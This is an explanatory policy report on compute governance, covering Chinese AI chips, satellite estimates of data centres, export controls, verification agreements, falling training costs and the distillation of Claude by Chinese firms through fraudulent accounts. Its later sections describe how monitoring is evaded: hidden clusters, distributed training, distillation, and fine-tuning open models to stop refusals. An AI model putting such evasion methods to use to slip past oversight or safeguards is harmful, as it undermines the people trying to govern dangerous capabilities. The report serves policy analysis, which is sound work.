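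Ascend chips do better at inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950, and said the chips were already handling substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for a response to begin, although their requests averaged about 98,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Much of the speed comes from caching, which lets the system reuse earlier work. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 97.2% of the input was cached. Each chip could process about 26,000 new tokens a second, or 930,000 including cached ones.

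These figures show that Huawei's chips are good enough for a large commercial service, but they are weaker evidence about training, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data almost constantly. But there are signs of progress in training too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as beginning to power training runs, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a food delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, the cluster would have the computing power of about 38,000 H100s. At the same utilisation as H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three months.

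### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

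Without access to the site, Cottier and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on and around each building, since a data centre has to remove about as much heat as its servers produce. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with an estimated combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Water vapour and blurred fan blades suggested that some of these buildings were running. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips had probably gone into the three buildings in operation, allowing four months between sale and use.

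The method can find a large site, but it cannot count the chips precisely. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so a run of 10^26 FLOP could take three to eleven weeks. Satellites also cannot show who is using the chips or for what. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a know-your-customer scheme. American law cannot impose such a scheme on a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs Huawei chips.

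### Whether export controls speed up a rival supply chain

If the United States refuses to sell chips to China, it preserves an American lead but gives Chinese companies more reason to build a supply chain that American officials can't see. Selling chips may keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, though it also gives them more compute for training.

The best evidence for refusing to export AI chips to China is how little it can make itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the shipment would provide more than three times the compute of Huawei's 2026 output. On Epoch AI's figures, a thirteenfold increase in Huawei's production would bring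 it to half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The council therefore overstates the gap when it says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's production.

The best evidence that Huawei's chips could become more competitive concerns software. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading developers kept finding faults in it. Epoch AI thinks Huawei could benefit in the same way as export controls push more work onto its Ascend chips. DeepSeek's published code fits this pattern, because any company with Ascend chips can now use the improvements. Chatham House makes a broader version of the argument, citing Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in 2023 despite American efforts to keep 5G technology from the company. But DeepSeek's code also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get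 them.

Huawei is currently short of parts rather than customers. Chinese memory makers cannot meet demand from Chinese chip designers, so if Nvidia took some of Huawei's customers, Huawei could probably sell the same chips to others. Allowing Nvidia to sell chips in China would therefore add to the country's compute for the next year or two without shrinking the rival supply chain much. The argument for selling gets stronger towards 2028, when Epoch AI expects memory to become less scarce and the weakness of Huawei's chips to matter more. Competition from Nvidia might then reduce Huawei's orders and slow its software development. Lifting the current export controls would still be unlikely to end Huawei's efforts, since it released the first version of its AI software in 2018, before the controls began.

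Selling American chips to China would do little for monitoring. An American regulator would still have to rely on Chinese companies for information about how the chips are used, and the Chinese government already distrusts tracking features in Nvidia's chips.

*AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the United States should export advanced compute, but not to China. This would help monitoring by keeping American chips, and the reporting conditions attached to them, in other countries' data centres. But Huawei may compete for those customers. TechNode reported in December that Huawei's cloud business was taking an Ascend 950 computing service to overseas markets. A developer in a third country could then rent compute that neither Nvidia nor an American cloud company had supplied.

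### China as a regulator

China could monitor its own supply chain much as the United States could monitor Nvidia's, because it has one leading chip designer, one leading chip manufacturer and one main maker of high-bandwidth memory, all within its jurisdiction.

China's domestic AI rules mostly concern services. Since August 2023, a company offering generative AI in China that could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a developer could train a very large model for internal use without filing anything under them. Chinese cloud companies generally have to verify their customers' identities under a cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017. This gives Chinese officials a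 basis that Americans lack for finding out who rents compute in China, but the cloud companies do not appear to have to report a customer whose training run passes a compute threshold.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. While the list is in draft, exporters already have to register each transfer, stating the technology's recipient, destination country, purpose and price. The duty also applies if a foreign owner takes control of the technology.

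China's commerce ministry would ban exports of some technologies and require licences for others. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the ban would cover AI for generating malicious code, while AI for finding software vulnerabilities would need an export licence. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

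Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or API would not. American law treated rented chips similarly until November 2026. The ministry also promises nearly automatic licences when Chinese companies build and run their own data centres abroad or have chips made there. Those exceptions would help Huawei's overseas cloud business grow.

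The register would show Chinese officials where AI technology goes, but little about training inside China, because a company that trains a model in Horinger and keeps it there exports nothing. The list is therefore closer to American export controls than to a system for overseeing AI development. The ministry's stated reasons do overlap with Western safety concerns. It wants to keep dangerous tools away from non-state groups and to keep AI under human control, and it called for international dialogue on the risk of AI spreading or escaping control. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) notes that Washington and Beijing had recently agreed to start talks on AI after President Xi Jinping visited the United States.

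### What an agreement would have to verify

Since neither government can monitor the other's chips on its own, some researchers have proposed that they do it together. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out a plan based on an international agreement that Scher and co-authors proposed in 2025. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier AI development, and the plan is correspondingly strict. States would ban training above a compute threshold, though people could keep using existing models. States would also move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips to ensure they went only to those data centres, and restrict research that made the threshold less effective. Each state would let the others check that it was complying.

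For the United States and China, this would mean opening a good deal to inspection:

| What inspectors would verify | On the American side | On the Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Output of Nvidia, Google and other designers, with access to factories in Taiwan and South Korea | Output of Huawei, SMIC and Chinese memory makers |
| Chips already in use | Data centres of hyperscalers, neoclouds and developers | Sites such as Horinger, plus smuggled chips |
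| What the chips are doing | Monitoring equipment in commercial clusters | The same |
| Secret programmes | Military data centres and classified research | The same |

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose adding limits on how many chips factories could make. They model their "Compute Pause Button" partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, and accept that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

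American chips would be harder to count accurately enough than Chinese ones. The 32,000 H100-equivalents needed for a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP are 3.6% of Huawei's 2026 output but 0.14% of Nvidia's. To rule out one hidden cluster of that size, a Chinese inspector would therefore need a count about 26 times as precise as an American inspector would. China would have at least as much reason to doubt the American count as the US would to doubt China's, although American officials tend to discuss verification as a problem of Chinese secrecy.

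China would find it hard to admit to having chips it was never supposed to have. If declaring smuggled chips led to prosecutions or new sanctions, their owners would keep them hidden, so an agreement would probably need an amnesty. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. A long public negotiation could therefore increase the amount of untracked compute.

Inspectors would also need to distinguish permitted work from banned training without learning commercial or military secrets. Barnett suggests that if neither side trusted the monitoring equipment, states could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the power was off. That is easy to verify, but the owners would lose all the revenue from using the chips for inference.

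Military sites may be the hardest to monitor. Each government could promise that its bases contained no large AI clusters, and satellites might find a cluster with a lot of cooling equipment. They would be much less likely to find a few thousand chips in a building that already used plenty of power for something else. If a government refused access, the other side would have trouble telling whether it was hiding a training run or only protecting unrelated secrets.

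## How more efficient training weakens compute monitoring

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a few thousand hidden chips become more useful every year. If a regulator sets a compute threshold today, in two years some models as capable as those it covers now will fall below it, even if every supplier reports honestly.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives early examples of falling costs. Training a model to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips had become cheaper. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance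 for a tenth of the price.

These gains come from better model designs, training methods, and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data may account for most of them.

### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers usually express progress as a factor *g*. If *g* is 3, a capability needs a third as much compute after a year. Some studies report a halving time instead, which converts as follows:

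*g* = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

The most cited estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That gives a *g* of 2.7, which people usually round to 3, and a range of about 2 to 6. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same range.

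Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got a much higher figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, to see how fast the compute requirement fell. The requirement fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 on a weighted average.

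Experiments have produced the lowest figures. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. Ho and colleagues revisited the question in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and got different answers from different methods.

| Estimate | Compute reduction per year | Uncertainty | What it covers |
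|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Not stated | Algorithms only, with data and model size fixed |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× after a data update | Main training phase, 2012 to 2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, statistical model | 6× | 2× to 50× | Mostly the main training phase |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2× to 400× | Mostly the main training phase |
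| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | All training |
| MIRI | 16× or 60×, depending on the averaging | 2× to 200× around a forecast of 20× | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's figure excludes gains from better data. The 2024 estimate excludes gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a model that reasons step by step. Scher measured how quickly anyone matched an earlier model by any means, including training on a stronger model's outputs.

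Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient also differ because there are few models to compare and developers often keep training compute secret. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that comparison to a full year would imply a 244-million-fold improvement. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but depend on their assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed in 2025 that all developers were equally efficient at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made their estimated rate of improvement as much as nine times too high.

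The figure of 60 is fragile in a similar way because it depends heavily on one capability level, at which the compute requirement apparently fell 30,000-fold in a year. Without that level, the same weighted average would be about 25. A reader commenting on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks. But the same reader forecast that the compute needed for one high score would fall about 13-fold in the following year, so the disagreement was smaller than it first seemed.

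For compute monitoring, the relevant rate is how fast other developers catch up by any means, so 3 is probably too low. A regulator could reasonably plan for 10 but should prepare for a faster rate.

### What happens to thresholds and cluster sizes

If a capability first needs a certain amount of compute, the later requirement is:

compute needed after *t* years = initial compute / *g*^*t*

Suppose that the first model able to help an amateur break into a power grid takes 10^26 FLOP to train. With *g* at 3, the requirement falls below 10^25 in about 2.1 years. With *g* at 60, this takes about seven months.

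A three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s. The table uses the same formula to show how long it would be before smaller clusters could reach the same capability, including a cluster of roughly 760 H100s, the size at which the American remote access rule begins to apply.

| Compute reduction per year | Needs 10^25 FLOP | Needs 760 H100s for three months | Needs one H100 for three months |
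|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 4.9 years | 8 years | 22 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 1.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 20× | 9 months | 15 months | 3.5 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 11 months | 2.5 years |

A fixed threshold therefore soon misses training runs that produce a given capability. The regulator could lower it every year, but suppliers would then have to report many more customers. At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips could have supported at most 200 simultaneous month-long runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the stock of chips tripled every year and *g* was 3, the number of runs that could produce the same capability would grow ninefold a year, to about 16,000 after two years. If *g* was 10, it would reach 180,000 in the same period.

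The regulator would also face pressure to raise the threshold, because more models exceed a fixed one every year and most of them are probably harmless. Both complaints would be fair, because no single threshold can match both the size of the largest training runs, which is growing, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability, which is falling.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. With *g* at 3, the cost of reaching a given capability would fall almost fourfold a year, so a $100 million training run would cost less than $7 million two years later. The paper concludes that monitoring has to cover more compute over time or a great deal from the start.

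Barnett thinks compute governance would probably become infeasible if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. Such cards are slower than an H100, so this would happen somewhat later than the table's last column suggests. Monitoring would become impractical much sooner, since no agency could inspect every company and university with a few hundred chips.

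### Whether small developers benefit as much

The longer forecasts in the table assume that efficiency improves as much for small training runs as for large ones, but there is evidence against this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. For small runs, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold.

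Much of the difference came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. In experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Someone with a small cluster would gain less from such an innovation than a frontier developer. However, the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of a run of 10^26, so the pattern may not hold at the scales that matter to a regulator.

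Data on finished models are less reassuring. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Some of the small models had probably learned from larger ones, but a regulator concerned with who can build models of a given capability would have to count those too.

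Restricting compute could also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers who cannot get more compute might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Export controls and strict thresholds might therefore encourage the kind of progress that makes them less effective.

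### Why new capabilities still appear on large clusters

Pilz, Heim and Brown accept that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls, but argue that monitoring large clusters remains useful. They distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone, including the developers with the most compute, can do more with the compute they have.

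If *g* is 10 and a new capability initially requires 10^26 FLOP, a leading developer that can use that much on a training run gets the capability immediately. A smaller company that can use 10^25 FLOP gets it a year later, and a university group that can use 10^23, which is about 32 H100s for three months, gets it after three years. By then the leader's 10^26 FLOP achieves what would originally have taken 10^29.

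The leader therefore stays ahead even if its budget never grows, and it also discovers the next dangerous capability first. In practice the gap may widen. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Pilz and colleagues note that frontier developers have become reluctant to publish their methods.

The study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues supports this argument. They attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They estimate that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69% for the same developer and period. The compute behind the top models grew about 5,000-fold during the period they studied, while shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

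But those data end in March 2025, and Epoch AI observed early in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Efficiency also varies within companies. Mertens and colleagues found that, even after allowing for release date, models near the top and bottom of the range at major developers differed 41-fold in efficiency. The size of a training run is therefore a poor guide to what a particular model can do.

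Pilz and colleagues' argument applies better to developers than to individual training runs. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with much less compute than xAI used for Grok 4, but was still one of the world's largest users of compute. A regulator looking for new capabilities should therefore pay more attention to a developer's total compute than to its largest run. Suppliers can measure that total fairly well, except when the developer owns its chips.

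Specialised models are an exception. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. One H100 at 40% utilisation could do that much computation in three days. If a similarly small model became useful for designing pathogens, its developer might never appear in a supplier's report.

### How long the warning lasts

For general-purpose models, monitoring large users of compute can give a regulator some warning. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or careless people the "critical period". Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls a similar gap an "adaptation buffer", and describes it as a limited time in which to prepare defences. If people have to train their own model, the warning is roughly:

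warning = log(compute first needed / compute others can get) / log(*g*) − time taken to notice the capability

Suppose the first model needs 10^26 FLOP, the people a government worries about can get 10^24, and the developer takes six months to discover what its model can do. The warning then lasts 18 months if *g* is 10, but only seven to eight months if *g* is 60.

Testing the model earlier would give the government more time. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss a dangerous ability until the model is widely available, in which case there may be no warning. Suppliers' records cannot prevent this, because finding the ability requires access to the model.

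Governments can also try to slow the spread of knowledge. If *g* fell from 10 to 3, the training compute required would take more than four years, rather than two, to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. Barnett suggests tracking leading researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work, which may be practical while few people can advance the frontier. But this would be far more intrusive than monitoring suppliers, and it would fail if AI systems could do the research. Epoch AI thinks automated research would speed up progress, though a shortage of compute for large training runs would probably limit the speedup.

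In practice, most people do not have to train the model themselves, because they can run one whose weights have been released or stolen. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag was six to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot easily train their models to pass. All of these lags are much shorter than the two years that someone with 10^24 FLOP would have to wait at a *g* of 10.

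Whether a few months are enough depends on what defenders have to do. A software company with early access to a frontier model can look for weaknesses in its own products and fix them. Lawfare describes this managed access as a head start for defenders, but notes that AI has so far been better at speeding up the discovery of weaknesses than at producing fixes. Users also have to install the fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

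Biological defences would probably take longer. A government might need to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or to restrict access to laboratory equipment, both of which Pilz and colleagues suggest. Sytsma (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, using a model in which falling costs steadily increase the number of people with a reason to acquire a dangerous capability. Sytsma recommends using the delay that controls provide to protect the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models have spread.

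Defenders may also have a better model than attackers, since the leading developers keep improving theirs. This advantage shrinks as models approach the point where further improvement is no longer useful, though the leading developers could still run many more copies of theirs. Even a large advantage may not help against a capability that favours attackers. A model that is very good at biology may be unable to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. In such cases, a warning is useful only if the government can stop the capability from spreading, or restrict the other ingredients of an attack, in time.

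Compute monitoring would also weaken during a pause by the leading developers, because chips would continue to accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two rival countries, one six months behind the other. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed development. After two years of growing compute, it would need less than six. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worthwhile when the time available to respond falls below about seven months, which happens after 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months. The inputs are illustrative, so the exact dates matter less than the finding that monitoring has to keep improving to give the same amount of warning.

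### Training spread over many sites

Developers may also be able to divide a large training run among many small data centres. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that this could let a determined developer evade existing compute thresholds, though at a higher cost than ordinary training.

Rahman's proposed response relies heavily on a chip registry. Distributed training is less efficient, so it needs more chips in total, and a registry covering most of the world's chips would make it hard to assemble that many unnoticed. Rahman would also require operators to register any cluster with a lot of memory, even if its chips are relatively slow, because large models need both memory and speed. Rewards for whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could help find operations the registry missed. Rahman has less confidence in monitoring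 internet traffic.

Regulators could also lower the size at which a cluster must be registered, but Barnett notes that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. The lower threshold would cover universities, hospitals and small companies that own their chips and have no cloud provider to report on them. Regulators would then deal with many more organisations than the 20 to 30 firms that own most of the world's AI compute.

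## Distillation, open weights and inference

A developer that cannot afford or hide a large training run may not need one. It can train its model on a stronger model's answers, download a model that another company has trained, or get better results from a finished model by letting it work for longer. Somebody still had to do a large training run, but a supplier monitoring this developer will see only a modest number of chips.

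### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A company starts with a student that already handles language reasonably well. It sends the teacher a great many prompts, usually about skills the student lacks, such as programming, and saves the answers. It throws out the poor ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For each answer, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

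loss = −sum of log(probability the student gave to each token the teacher wrote)

The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. If the company has also collected the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to imitate the intermediate steps too. The teacher can also grade the student's answers, and the company can use the grades for reinforcement learning. OpenAI, quoted by Computer Weekly, describes Chinese companies combining several of these techniques in multi-stage pipelines.

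Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The current dispute is about companies that secretly distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

The copying step needs little compute. A common approximation for training is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Suppose that each exchange provided 2,000 tokens of training text, and that the student uses 100 billion parameters to process each token. Training on all of the exchanges once would take:

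6 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 ≈ 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is less than 0.2% of the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run, an amount about 170 H100s could supply in a month. If the exchanges were ten times longer, as records of long programming tasks might be, finishing in a month would take about 1,700 H100s. Writing the answers also took compute, but on chips serving Claude, so it would not appear in the records of Alibaba's suppliers.

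These figures leave out the student's original training, which distillation doesn't replace. But training a useful student may have taken less than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had not identified Alibaba or DeepSeek as having trained a model above that level.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that export controls limit distillation because doing it at scale still requires advanced chips. This is probably true of the student model's original training and of reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate huge numbers of answers itself. The argument is less convincing for the copying step, which a company could do on a few hundred rented chips.

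### What the laboratories have reported

OpenAI has complained publicly about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a House committee that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation*. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

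Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. In February 2026 it reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The September counts were much larger. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) gives Anthropic's totals for five companies, which cover different periods:

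| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

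Some of this traffic came from the companies' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period.

In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic had counted only 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. If both counts are complete, Alibaba must have made at least 122 million more exchanges in the following eight weeks, or 2.2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic recorded a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have found accounts it had missed in June.

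Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Global Times. The fullest reply has come from China's commerce ministry, whose spokesperson called the American allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including in the United States, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the claims about fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

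Several independent researchers raised a different objection in July, telling the South China Morning Post that nobody had produced evidence that Moonshot distilled American models to make Kimi K3. Some pointed to the model's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September figures are evidence that Moonshot collected data, but they do not show how much that data contributed to any Kimi model.

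Anthropic also has an interest in making these accusations, since it competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on them. It bases its attributions largely on its own account data. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have since made similar accusations. On 8 September they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its other name, Z.AI). MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. This supports Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American developers.

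### Who can detect it

The developer of the teacher model is best placed to notice distillation. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. Anthropic also compares IP addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and has traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers this way.

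Distillation is still hard to spot one account at a time. Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day came from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 860 exchanges per account, which a busy programming team could plausibly produce. Resellers also mix distillation requests with those of other customers. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

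The cloud company that rents chips to the student's developer has much less evidence of distillation. It sees a customer load some text files and train a model on perhaps 170 chips for a month, as many companies do when they adapt a model to their own business. It cannot normally read the files, and even if it could, it might not recognise Claude's writing. Collecting the answers takes the customer hardly any compute, so that stage would not show up in a count of operations.

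Cloud companies can help more when they sell access to the teacher model. Anthropic says distillers spread their requests across its own service and third-party cloud platforms, so a platform may have records of part of the pattern. For this reason, Anthropic shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other developers. A regulator could require identity checks for heavy users of frontier models, but the checks would have to link thousands of small accounts, whereas Egan and Heim designed theirs for a few very large customers.

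Developers' defences seem to be improving. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presents early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. A 90% cut would still leave about 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, more than Anthropic attributed to MiniMax's entire campaign in February. Anthropic also found in experiments that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

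The experiments also showed, more worryingly for safety, that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because the student picks up general reasoning ability. It does not pick up the teacher's safeguards. A regulator who knew the student's training compute would therefore probably underestimate what the student could do.

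American law so far offers few ways to address unauthorised distillation. Fortune (2026) notes that export controls do not cover it when it is done at scale. Just Security published a proposal to escalate in stages, using sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. The government would then use the chip supply to punish distillation, but would still depend on AI developers to find out who was doing it.

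### Why an open-weight model runs on so few chips

Downloading an open-weight model takes even less compute than distilling a closed one. According to Epoch AI's figures, the best open models are on average about four months behind the best closed ones, so anyone who waits that long can get a model close to the current frontier without training anything.

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips because the developer has to process trillions of tokens within months. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 500 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Running the model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. If the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time, a 1,000-token answer takes:

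2 × 10^11 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP

One H100 at its peak speed could do that in a fifth of a second. The number of chips needed to run a model therefore depends mainly on memory. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 could store the weights, and 16 (two ordinary servers) would leave some room for the text the model is working on. Newer chips have more memory, and storing the weights less precisely makes the files smaller, usually with some loss of quality.

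No supplier could usefully investigate every customer with 16 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security set its remote access limit nearly 50 times higher in November 2026. The weights also fit on a single hard drive, so Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove that everyone had deleted a dangerous model, even if they had.

Suppliers can still help before release, while the developer needs a large cluster. Their records of the training run could let a regulator ask for safety tests, but only if the regulator gets them before the weights are public. Several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, however, and an American or European regulator would have trouble getting records of a run in China.

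Open release can also spread capabilities gained through distillation. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models, and has warned that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivals Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos, at hacking. GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks in Epoch AI's test. It is unclear how much of that ability came from distillation, but anyone whose computer has enough memory can now use it.

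### Changing a model after release

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to specialise it or change its behaviour. Someone might use it to teach a model legal terminology, or to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

Suppose that someone fine-tunes the same open-weight model on 50,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each:

6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP

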